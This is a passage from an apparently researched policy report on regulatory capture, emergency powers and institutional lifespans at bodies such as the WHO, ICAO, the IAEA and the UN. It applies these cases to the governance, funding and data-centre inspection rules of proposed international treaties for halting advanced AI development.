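The necessary reward depends on what the company offers. If a cash bribe is so risky that λ is 4, a reward of 20 is enough. A job offer is often legal, and the company gets useful work in return, so its λ might be only 0.25, and the reward would have to be 80. These values are invented, but Laffont and Tirole do consider hopes of a future job a more common influence than bribes. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers who were too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career. Companies can also build friendships with officials, refrain from criticizing the agency in public,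 or give money to politicians with influence over it.

In the model, the legislature does best by rewarding honest reports and reducing the stake. It reduces the stake by giving a company that claims high costs weaker incentives to cut them, so a low-cost company gains less by pretending its costs are high. This makes production less efficient even if nobody offers a bribe, so an investigator who finds no corrupt payments cannot conclude that the industry's influence did no harm.

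In the model, opposing interest groups also do not always cancel each other out. Suppose that production causes pollution. The company wants the agency to hide proof that its costs are low, because that protects its profit. Local residents gain only if the agency hides proof that costs are high, because without that proof the legislature gives a high-cost company weaker incentives to cut its costs, and the company produces less and pollutes less. The legislature then has to guard against both groups. In this model, a group gains power when it wants information withheld, a result that also appears in the published article, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

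Laffont and Tirole assume that officials can hide evidence but cannot forge it. An inspector who earned a bonus for each violation, however, might exaggerate doubtful evidence. They also assume that the legislature wants the best for society, but the member states that set an international inspector's pay would include the industry's home governments. For a halt body, the stakes could also be far too high to rely on rewards alone. If hiding a training run were worth US$1 billion to a company and λ were 1, the inspector's reward would have to be US$500 million. It would be more practical to make hidden payments harder and to give the same evidence to several people, so that the company would have to bribe all of them.

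### Telling capture from honest agreement

An agency may agree with an industry because the industry is right. Stigler recommended working out a regulation's true purpose from who gained by it, but almost every regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars have diagnosed capture far too readily on this basis. They ask for three things:

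- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift

They show that some well-known evidence is weak by this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have often cited his letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected.

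Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, so abolishing the agency would be a mistake. They call capture corrosive when companies get rules relaxed or left unenforced, rather than using them to keep competitors out. A halt body would have to worry mainly about this kind. Officials may also absorb an industry's assumptions through long contact without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if companies had intended it and the public had suffered.

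Their standard will miss some real cases, as they accept, because companies seldom record improper influence where outsiders can find it. Without such records, an investigator could look for drafts that changed after private meetings, or for companies that got better treatment than others in the same position. Independent experts reaching the same conclusion from the same evidence would count in an agency's favour, as would frequent decisions that cost the industry a lot of money.

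### Tobacco companies and the WHO

The tobacco industry is unusual because outsiders have been able to read its internal records. American companies had to release millions of pages after lawsuits that ended in a 1998 settlement with state governments. The WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, then asked four outside experts to search the documents for attempts to influence the organization. Their report for the WHO, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), describes a campaign that was "elaborate, well financed, sophisticated, and usually invisible".

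Tobacco companies put their own consultants into WHO positions and lobbied delegates from developing countries to resist anti-tobacco resolutions, according to CBS News' *WHO Slams Big Tobacco's Global Tactics*. They also secretly monitored meetings, obtained confidential documents and tried to get the WHO's budget cut (Los Angeles Times' *Drive to Fight Anti-Smoking Efforts Reported*). *Tobacco in Australia*, an online reference work, lists attempts to turn the FAO and the World Bank against the WHO's policy. In Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*, David Davies of Philip Morris denied that the industry's documents showed any obstruction of the WHO's work, but conceded that the company had probably been "too aggressive".

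One target was a study of passive smoking by the WHO's cancer research agency. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who examined the documents in 2000, found that the study cost about US$2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend as much in one year to counter it. The results, published in 1998, suggested that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16 per cent. The study was too small to rule out chance, and some newspapers reported that the WHO had found no link.

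The tobacco industry had more success with pesticides. Patricia McDaniel, Gina Solomon and Ruth Malone reported in 2005 that companies had hired former agency scientists to write reports for regulators, including one for the WHO on fungicides used on tobacco. They concluded that this had changed the outcome in the industry's favour. Few people pay attention to fungicide safety limits, so the companies met little opposition, much as Stigler's theory would predict.

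The tobacco companies lost on the larger questions. The WHO's cancer agency concluded in 2002 that passive smoking causes lung cancer, and in 2003 the World Health Assembly adopted a treaty on tobacco control. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) describes the industry's campaign against that treaty. Companies claimed that it would damage poor countries' economies and conflict with trade agreements, and they used requests for consultation to delay decisions. The documents prove the industry's intent beyond reasonable doubt, but they show that it captured a few technical decisions rather than the WHO as a whole.

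Godlee reports in *Tobacco industry's smoke screen blown* that the four experts called for stronger rules on conflicts of interest. The tobacco treaty goes further, obliging governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. This is easier for tobacco than for most industries, because health agencies do not need cigarette companies' help to do their work.

### Sugar and influenza

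In 2003, American sugar producers threatened the WHO's funding over a report that experts had written for the WHO and the FAO. The report advised people to get less than 10 per cent of their energy from free sugars, which include added sugar and the sugar in honey and fruit juice. The producers' trade group, the Sugar Association, said 25 per cent was acceptable.

The WHO published the report anyway. But the global strategy on diet that governments adopted in 2004 advised people to limit sugar without giving a figure. The American government had attacked the report's science, and developing countries that exported sugar feared losing sales. In 2015 the WHO issued a guideline that restored the 10 per cent limit and suggested going below 5 per cent. The threat was an open attempt at capture. It didn't change the secretariat's position, but it may have helped to weaken the 2004 strategy, although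 the exporting countries had their own reasons to object.

The dispute over influenza is harder to judge. The WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza in June 2009, which activated some governments' advance contracts for vaccine. The pandemic was milder than many had feared. A year later, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that three scientists who helped prepare the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had taken money from companies that made those drugs. The WHO had not published these payments with the guidance. It also kept secret, until August 2010, the names of the committee members who advised it on the pandemic, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure.

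In 2011, an international review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that companies had tried to influence the WHO's decisions. But it criticized the secrecy and how the WHO handled conflicts of interest.

Fineberg's committee probably reached the right conclusion. Governments had been worried about a deadly strain of bird flu since 2004, and a new virus was spreading on several continents by June 2009, so an adviser with no ties to industry could easily have supported both decisions. But the committee worked mainly from interviews and the WHO's own files. Without anything like the tobacco archive, it would have struggled to find influence that a company wanted to hide. The WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the advisers' interests at the start.

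In 2016, after years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted one set of rules for dealing with companies, charities, foundations and universities. Under them, the WHO refuses to work with the tobacco and arms industries, checks other partners for conflicts of interest and lists them in a public register. It does not accept staff on loan from companies. Critics fear the rules make corporate involvement look respectable, since a company that passes the checks can claim the WHO's approval.

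The rules would make it harder to place a consultant secretly in the WHO. They would not have stopped the sugar producers, who applied pressure through the US Congress, and they do little to limit donors' power to choose programmes by earmarking funds.

### ICAO's environmental committee

ICAO depends much more on the industry it regulates. Its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, a group of experts nominated by governments, drafts standards for aircraft noise and emissions, which the Council then adopts. Airlines, manufacturers, airports, air traffic services and business aviation each have an association as an observer. Environmental groups share one observer, the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation. The committee meets in private and does not publish its working papers.

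A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that only the manufacturers have detailed data on what new engines can achieve, and they would share less of it if competitors could read it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the committee has accepted the manufacturers' claims too easily.

In 2016 the committee agreed on the first limits for aeroplanes' carbon dioxide emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that supports stricter limits, estimated that new aircraft in 2028 would have to burn about 4 per cent less fuel in cruise than those delivered in 2015. It expected market forces alone to cut fuel use by more than 10 per cent over the same period. If that is right, the standard required almost no improvement beyond what the market would have produced anyway. Corrosive capture could explain this, but so could the committee's criteria.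 They require a standard to be technically feasible and economically reasonable, so it tends to follow what manufacturers can already do.

### The offset scheme and its baseline

The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which ICAO's Assembly adopted in 2016, requires airlines to pay for emission cuts elsewhere when international flights emit more than a baseline. The original baseline was average emissions in 2019 and 2020. The pandemic then grounded much of the world's fleet, which would have lowered the baseline sharply and made airlines pay for much more of their later emissions.

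The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, asked for a baseline of 2019 alone. In June 2020 the ICAO Council agreed to this for the scheme's pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023. In 2022 the Assembly set the baseline for later years at 85 per cent of the 2019 level.

With round numbers, let emissions be 100 in 2019 and 40 in 2020, and suppose that they later return to 100:

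| Baseline | Level | Emissions to offset |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 (original rule) | 70 | 30 |
| 2019 alone (pilot phase) | 100 | 0 |
| 85 per cent of 2019 (from 2024) | 85 | 15 |

Emissions stayed below the 2019 level throughout the three-year pilot phase, so airlines had nothing to offset. They must offset about 15 per cent of their 2024 emissions on the routes covered, and have until January 2028 to buy and cancel the credits for 2024 to 2026. Countries can choose whether to join until 2027, when most of those with large airlines are due to take part.

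ICAO defended the change by arguing that the original formula would have put an inappropriate economic burden on airlines. This argument is serious because nobody had chosen the formula with a pandemic in mind, and many governments were already rescuing their airlines. A government that cared about both jobs and the climate might have made the same decision without any lobbying.

The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The industry asked for a specific change, the Council granted it, and the result was a weaker climate rule. But governments were already so worried that the lobbying may not have caused the decision. The Assembly's later compromise, about halfway between the two earlier baselines, also counts against strong capture. Records of which alternatives the Council considered and why it rejected them would help settle the question.

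### The IAEA's two duties

The IAEA both promotes atomic energy and polices its misuse. These tasks can conflict even if no company lobbies the Agency, because an agency that wants nuclear power to grow has a reason to play down its dangers.

Several countries have decided that the same body should not both promote and oversee nuclear energy. The United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s and gave regulation to a separate agency. Japan took nuclear regulation away from its industry ministry after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires governments to keep regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. The IAEA, which provides the treaty's secretariat, still has both duties itself.

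The conflict is worse for some parts of the agency's work than for others. Many nuclear companies belong to governments, so influence from the industry and from its home state can be hard to tell apart. But the industry as a whole gains little from hiding a weapons programme, because such a programme would damage public support for nuclear power everywhere. It could gain more from lenient judgements about accidents and radiation. The agency's promotional work also gives developing countries a reason to accept and pay for inspections.

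Critics of the nuclear industry often point to a 1959 agreement between the IAEA and the WHO. If either organization plans work in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The critics say this gives the IAEA a veto over research into the health effects of radiation. The WHO replies that it has similar agreements with other UN bodies and that this one does not limit its independence.

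The agreement requires consultation but has no rule for disagreements between the two organizations, so it does not clearly create a veto. The WHO's record is also evidence against a veto. In 2005 a group of UN agencies led by the IAEA announced that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. The next year the WHO published an estimate of about 9,000 deaths that included less exposed people in the region, and its cancer agency estimated about 16,000 across Europe. These figures cover different populations and are very uncertain, but an effective veto would probably have prevented publication of the larger ones. The agreement might still discourage the WHO from starting some studies, which would be much harder to detect.

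### Giving a third party the regulator's powers

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1991) proposes a remedy for capture that lets agencies keep working closely with industry. When the same inspectors and companies deal with each other repeatedly, they can learn to trust each other and solve problems without going to court. But long relationships also make corrupt bargains easier to arrange. Agencies can reduce that risk by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, though they then lose much of the cooperation.

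Their solution is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party, such as a trade union for workplace safety or an environmental organization for pollution. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this would make bribing the official useless, because someone else would already have the evidence.

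A company could also try to buy off the group. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let groups compete for the role, so that a rival could expose and replace a group that had become too friendly with the industry.

They also argue that some capture is desirable. A company that does more than the law requires and openly admits its problems risks an inspector using the admission to punish it. A sympathetic inspector makes it safer for the company to be open, and both sides do better. The same sympathy may make the inspector reluctant to punish real evasion, but a third party that can prosecute would limit this harm.

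Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their proposals, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. In Laffont and Tirole's example of the polluting company, a public-interest group may also want some information kept from the legislature, which is another reason for caution.

ICAO has adopted only part of this model. Its environmental observer takes part in the committee's work and can read its papers, but must keep them confidential. The observer can object to a standard in meetings, but it has little power if the others ignore it, and it cannot challenge the standard in court.

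The full version would be risky for a halt body. The body's files could contain details of how to build the systems the halt was meant to stop, so each additional reader would make a leak more likely. Instead, a small number of vetted outsiders could see the evidence and have the right to demand a second inspection. They would need enough expertise to tell when a company's explanation was false, and many people with that expertise work for the AI companies.

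## Emergency powers and the decision to end them

In an emergency, an organization may have to act before anyone can review its work or its members can vote. Members may welcome this while the danger lasts, but it becomes a problem if the organization keeps its extra powers afterward or if nobody can agree that the danger has passed.

### SARS and the travel warnings

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a previously unknown form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. It infected 8,096 people and killed 774 across 32 areas (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019, *International authority and the emergency problematique*). The health regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only a few known diseases, such as cholera and plague. The WHO could not publicize an outbreak unless the affected government agreed, and governments that feared for their trade or prestige often reported nothing.

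By then the WHO was also collecting reports from medical networks on the internet, so it learned of SARS despite China's early denials. It issued a global alert in March 2003. In April it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and it later extended the warnings to ten areas in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada. No rule authorized these warnings, and the secretariat did not ask the affected governments or the World Health Assembly first. Its public criticism of China also broke with the WHO's usual practice. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) reports that the affected governments protested but also worked to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings.

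Toronto's experience shows how hard it is to judge when an emergency is over. The WHO warned against travel there on 23 April and withdrew the warning within a week, after strong Canadian protests and a fall in new cases. Ontario ended its own state of emergency on 17 May. Days later, doctors found a second cluster that had been spreading unnoticed in a hospital. A longer travel warning would probably not have prevented the second cluster, but officials had mistaken a temporary drop in cases for the end of the outbreak.

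Scholars disagree about whether the WHO's conduct was slack. Andrew Cortell and Susan Peterson thought it was, while Adam Kamradt-Scott argued that the purposes in the WHO's constitution could justify the conduct. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the concept fits badly, because most members welcomed the warnings and only the few they harmed objected. The Assembly's reaction supports him. In May 2003 it asked the Director-General to use unofficial reports and to alert other countries to health threats after informing the government concerned, so any slack was brief.

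Governments had been discussing new regulations since the mid-1990s but had made little progress, partly because nobody knew how to write rules for unknown diseases. The WHO could now present SARS as the model. The International Health Regulations of 2005, in force since 2007, cover any event that might spread disease between countries. A government must respond within 24 hours when the WHO asks it to verify a report. If the government refuses the WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

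Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen see this as turning improvised powers into permanent ones. That is broadly right, but governments also attached conditions. The WHO must now consult the affected state before it declares an emergency, and its recommendations are not binding.

### Who declares a health emergency, and who ends it

The Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten other states through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. If the Director-General and the affected state agree that the event meets this definition, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If the Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether there is an emergency.

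The committee also advises on when to end an emergency (WHO 2023). The Director-General chooses its members from lists of experts, and the affected state can nominate one. Kamradt-Scott considers the duty to consult the committee and the state a significant check, but Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think it very weak because the Director-General has the last word. The July 2022 decision on mpox, a viral disease, supports them. Director-General Tedros declared an emergency although nine of the 15 committee members who gave a view opposed doing so.

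The Director-General ends an emergency by much the same procedure. An affected state can propose ending it and put its case to the committee, but the regulations give the Assembly no vote. The emergency has no expiry date, though the Director-General's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless he or she renews them. They cannot continue beyond the second annual Assembly after the declaration.

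The WHO has not kept to that last limit for polio. It declared an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its temporary recommendations more than eleven years later. This is weak evidence of institutional self-interest, because the virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan and the committee acknowledged concern about the delay. But a time limit does little if the official it restrains can keep renewing the emergency measures and nobody objects.

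The WHO's advice can also outlast an emergency. According to ASIL Insights (2024), a plain reading of the regulations suggests that the WHO can issue "standing recommendations" without declaring an emergency. Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023 and issued standing recommendations on the disease that August. These were not binding, so they did not prolong any real power over governments.

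It is hard for outsiders to judge whether an emergency should have ended when the criteria use words like "extraordinary". *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, by Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, examines 101 statements by emergency committees. It finds that the statements have become more detailed since the pandemic, but it still calls for a standard interpretation of the criteria.

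Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, in a process that the United States had started, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*). The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or may do so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption. They also create a committee of member states to discuss how governments apply the regulations, but the committee cannot enforce them.

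Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments. Seven of them said they needed their parliaments' approval first. A pandemic emergency would therefore lack legal force in some large countries, at least for now. The amendments also left the Director-General in charge of both declaring and ending emergencies. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen had suggested separating the decision to declare an emergency from the choice of measures. For example, the secretariat could choose the measures only after a body of member states had declared an emergency.

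### When emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen calls the WHO's actions in 2003 an "authority leap", an abrupt and open expansion of power that an organization justifies by necessity. He gives several reasons why such powers tend to become permanent. An organization can rarely take them unless its strongest members support or tolerate the move, and those members then have little reason to give them up. Revoking the powers often requires unanimity or a large majority. And if the organization seems to have handled the crisis well, its supporters can cite that success the next time.

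Some emergency powers get cut back and others don't. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations article in which Kreuder-Sonnen summarizes his book, attributes the difference to which side wins the argument over whether the powers are proportionate. Defenders of the powers do better when people still feel threatened and the measures appear to work, while opponents do better when the measures violate rights that almost everyone accepts.

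His clearest comparison is the UN Security Council's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within three weeks, the Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Many of the duties it imposed came from a treaty that most states had not yet ratified. Some governments objected that the Council had no power to legislate for the world, but it legislated again in 2004, 2014 and 2017.

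The Council also required states to freeze the assets of people it suspected of terrorism, without a hearing. This provoked much stronger opposition. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the European measures implementing the sanctions, and the Council gradually made concessions. The United States and most other permanent members had wanted to keep both powers, so the strongest states' wishes cannot explain why only one survived intact.

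One of the Council's concessions changed what happened when its members disagreed about removing a name from the list. Removal had required all 15 members of a committee to agree, so any one of them could keep a person on the list. From 2011, if an independent ombudsperson recommended removal, the name came off after 60 days unless all 15 members agreed to keep it or one of them referred the case to the full Council.

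Persuasion alone may not have achieved this. The court could stop EU members from enforcing the sanctions, which gave the Council a practical reason to compromise. Kreuder-Sonnen also tests his theory on only six cases, including the WHO's handling of influenza in 2009, where he finds that the backlash led to new restrictions.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also warn of an "emergency trap", in which an organization with emergency powers finds it easier and more tempting to declare further emergencies. The WHO's record supports this only modestly. The WHO declared eight emergencies between 2007 and the end of 2024, and it was slow to declare the one over Ebola in 2014.

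Kreuder-Sonnen's theory would be troubling for an AI halt. SARS visibly made people ill, and the number of cases then fell, but a successful halt would prevent an event that nobody had ever seen. The longer the halt worked, the easier it would be to argue that the danger had been exaggerated, whether or not it had changed.

### How organizations end

Members can also take back powers by closing the organization that holds them, but organizations often stop being useful long before they close. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) covers international economic organizations that had a secretariat, from 1950 onward. She counted about 52 per cent as alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. About 10 per cent were effectively dead. The other 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept their offices open and held some meetings but achieved little.

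In 2020, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found a much higher death rate. Of 561 intergovernmental organizations created since 1815, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. The two results are compatible because she included every field and a much longer period. In later work she found that wars and other outside shocks were a leading cause of death, and that new organizations and those with few members were most at risk.

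Departures also matter, although the size of the departing state may matter less than expected. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organizations are more likely to collapse when a larger share of their members leave, but that they tend to survive the exit of a leading regional power. Many such powers later return, often after reforms, but a halt might not last long enough for them to do so.

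Gray finds that organizations are more likely to stay active if they can attract talented staff and make policy independently. The cause could also run the other way, because talented people avoid failing organizations. In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record to tell a temporary lull from decline. This comparison would work poorly for a halt body, which could go on carrying out thousands of inspections a year after the danger had passed.

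The UN inspection commission for Iraq, UNMOVIC, is a rare example of an inspectorate that its members closed deliberately. Its inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the invasion, but it kept an office in New York, where its staff studied satellite images and wrote up what they had learned. Iraq's oil revenue paid for the commission. The Security Council ended its mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none. Russia abstained because it wanted the inspectors to certify first that Iraq had disarmed.

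The Council planned the closure with some care, returning the unspent money to Iraq and arranging to restrict public access to documents that could help someone build weapons. But the commission had stayed open for more than four years after its last inspection. Its mandate had no end date, so closing it required a new decision, which any permanent member could have vetoed.

### Whether a halt should lapse or stand

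Suppose a halt body has nine members, a decision needs six votes, and five members want to continue the halt. If the halt lapses unless members renew it, it ends, because its supporters are one vote short. If it stands until members repeal it, it continues, because its four opponents are two votes short. In the spatial model, too, the outcome depended on whether members had to approve an action or stop it.

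The gap between the two defaults grows with the number of votes required:

| Votes required for a decision | Supporters needed if the halt lapses unless renewed | Supporters needed if it stands unless repealed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

UN sanctions on North Korea show both defaults. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, which 13 of the Security Council's 15 members had supported. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. It closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained because Russia could not repeal them without American, British and French consent.

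A halt that lapses unless renewed is therefore at risk of ending too early. A government that wanted to restart development would need to win over only a few others, and it would know the date of the vote well in advance. It could threaten other members, as the United States did before the shipping vote of October 2025, or offer to support renewal in return for an exemption.

A halt can also be kept in place too long. UN sanctions on Iraq lasted from 1990 to 2003, and for much of that time the United States and Britain could keep them in place even when other permanent members wanted to relax them. Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors gave them serious reasons to do so, but later searches found that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991.

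In that case governments kept the restrictions going, but the staff of a halt body would also have an interest in prolonging the halt. Under a repeal rule, they could do this without lying about the danger, by avoiding studies that might show the halt was no longer needed. A renewal rule would not remove this interest, and it would give staff a reason to stress the most alarming evidence before every vote. Under either rule, members would need advice from people whose jobs did not depend on whether the halt continued.

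Lifting a halt too early is probably a worse error than lifting it too late if the danger is as serious as the halt's supporters believe, because a company might need only months to build a system that nobody could later control. Members could try to limit the damage by making the halt easy to restore. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision for UN sanctions. If one of the other parties complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the provision in 2025, although Russia and China denied that the sanctions had legally returned. But restoring a halt would not undo what companies had learned while it was lifted.

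Keeping a halt too long does harm more slowly, for example by delaying medical advances for years. It could also destroy the halt, because a state that cannot win a repeal vote may leave or cheat. Some states might refuse to join if they thought they could never end it. The repeal rule therefore protects a halt less than the table suggests.

States could set different defaults for different measures. As in the health regulations, the main restriction could stand until members ended it, while measures the secretariat took on its own authority expired quickly. For example, if inspectors shut down a data centre on suspicion, it could reopen after 30 days unless members voted to keep it closed.

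## How the proposed bodies for an AI halt would be governed

Several groups have drafted treaties for an AI halt, but no government has adopted one. The two most complete drafts aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website hosts *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA).

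In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a similar agreement centered on the United States and China. A version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The two drafts share most of their wording, so the second adds little independent support where they agree.

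Both limit training, the computation that turns data into a working AI system. They ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so some developers had already exceeded the ceiling. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed the same ceiling but left states to negotiate the agency that would enforce it.

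| | ISIA treaty | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | Conference of all parties, council of 15, secretariat | Council of the United States and China, technical body | Yearly conference; agency to be negotiated |
| Ordinary decisions | Council majority | Both council members | No rule |
| Head | Two-thirds of the council; four years, renewable once | Both council members; four years, renewable once | No rule |
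| Staff | Few rules; parties place representatives in one division | Few rules; governments supply many inspectors | No rule |
| Money | Dues from all parties | Dues from council members | No rule |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Council majority | Both council members | Protocol to be negotiated |
| Disputes | Council | Council | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
| End of the halt | No end date | No end date; conditions suggested outside the treaty text | Agency may lift the cap |

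### A council of fifteen or a council of two

Under the ISIA treaty, each party has one vote in the conference, which adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats, but they have no veto. If all fifteen members vote, eight can approve most decisions. Changes to technical limits need only a majority of those present and voting, and ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough if only ten members attend.

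If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training ceiling, the size at which a computer cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is close to the arrangement in which urgent measures expire quickly while the main restriction stands. But the treaty has no rule against reissuing a lapsed change, so a determined Director-General could keep renewing one, as the WHO has done with its polio recommendations.

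Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the council can do nothing new unless both members agree, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body therefore lacks the freedom that the secretariat had in the earlier two-veto example. If the United States and China disagree, the existing limits stay in place. But AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation allows more capable AI each year.

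Other states can join this agreement but have no vote. The two council members can invite some of them to discussions, admit new council members or amend the agreement without asking the rest. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no halt could work without both countries, and that a small council can respond quickly. They are probably right about the first point, but it doesn't follow that every other government should have no say. A government that lost a dispute under these rules would have little reason to think it had been treated fairly.

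The notes to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty acknowledge a similar problem with the larger council. Governments might not trust the agency to be independent of its most powerful members, so the notes suggest that states could centralize fewer functions or start with a treaty between two countries.

### The head, the staff and the budget

Both drafts let the council reappoint the head once, which gives its members influence over the head during the first term. In the ISIA treaty, two-thirds of the council can also recall the Director-General, so ten governments could do this at a single meeting. To remove Bustani, the United States needed a special session of the whole OPCW membership. The treaty's article on the agency's organs requires no grounds or hearing for a recall, though the Administrative Tribunal thought Bustani should have had both.

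Under the two-member council, a head who satisfied either Washington or Beijing could probably avoid dismissal. But either government could block a reappointment or a successor, and the article has no rule for filling a vacancy.

The drafts have few rules about staff. Their articles on organs list divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and other work, but they don't cover contracts, secondment or later employment. They also lack the ban on staff taking instructions from governments that the founding treaties of the IAEA, the WHO and ICAO all contain.

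The ISIA treaty requires each party to provide a representative to the secretariat's Research Controls division, which decides which AI research to ban. A government whose companies wanted to pursue a line of research would have its own representative in the office deciding whether to ban it. This could help the division understand what each country is doing, but it also removes the distinction between states directing the secretariat collectively and influencing it individually.

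The treaty's funding rules are more careful. All parties pay dues on a scale based on the UN's, within limits that the council sets. They can also make voluntary contributions, but the listed purposes are safety research, training and similar help for members. Inspections are not on the list, which would make it harder for a donor to fund inspections of only its rivals.

In Scher and colleagues' agreement, only council members pay, in shares they decide themselves. Suppose the United States and China each pay half of a budget of 100, and fixed costs are 80, as in the earlier example. If either withheld its share, the technical body would be 30 short of its fixed costs and could not pay for any other work. Neither draft's budget article provides for a reserve.

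### Inspecting data centres

Both drafts cover any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them to declared sites, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

The drafts differ most over training runs in the middle band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. In the ISIA treaty, a government reports the planned run and supplies the code, and the run may go ahead if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days. The agency can extend its review any number of times, and the government can appeal to the Director-General or the council if the delay is excessive. If members underfunded the agency, some runs might go ahead because nobody had time to examine them.

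In Scher and colleagues' version, no project can start until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. The inspectors also check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Requiring approval first is much safer if inspectors are overworked, because projects they haven't reviewed can't start. But either country could refuse harmless projects, including the other's medical research, to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

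Both drafts provide challenge inspections for suspected violations, which a government must admit within 24 hours. Each party can face up to 20 a year unless the council changes the limit. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent delays, but a state could still exclude the most experienced ones, as Iran did when it withdrew its consent for IAEA inspectors.

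The ISIA council approves these inspections by majority vote. Scher and colleagues' rules require the consent of both council members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. No other country would have that right, even though these two most need watching.

Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's own intelligence services. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered, so a captured secretariat could not hide one side's violations from the other. Third countries would be worse off, because whatever they told the inspectors would go straight to two foreign governments. Iraq complained that this happened secretly under UNSCOM, but here the agreement would require it.

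Large sites could also break the compute limit too quickly for a challenge inspection to prevent it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, but 100,000 would need less than three hours. An inspection at a day's notice could only document the violation. To prevent it, inspectors would have to be on site already, and Scher and colleagues would initially give them continuous access to the chips.

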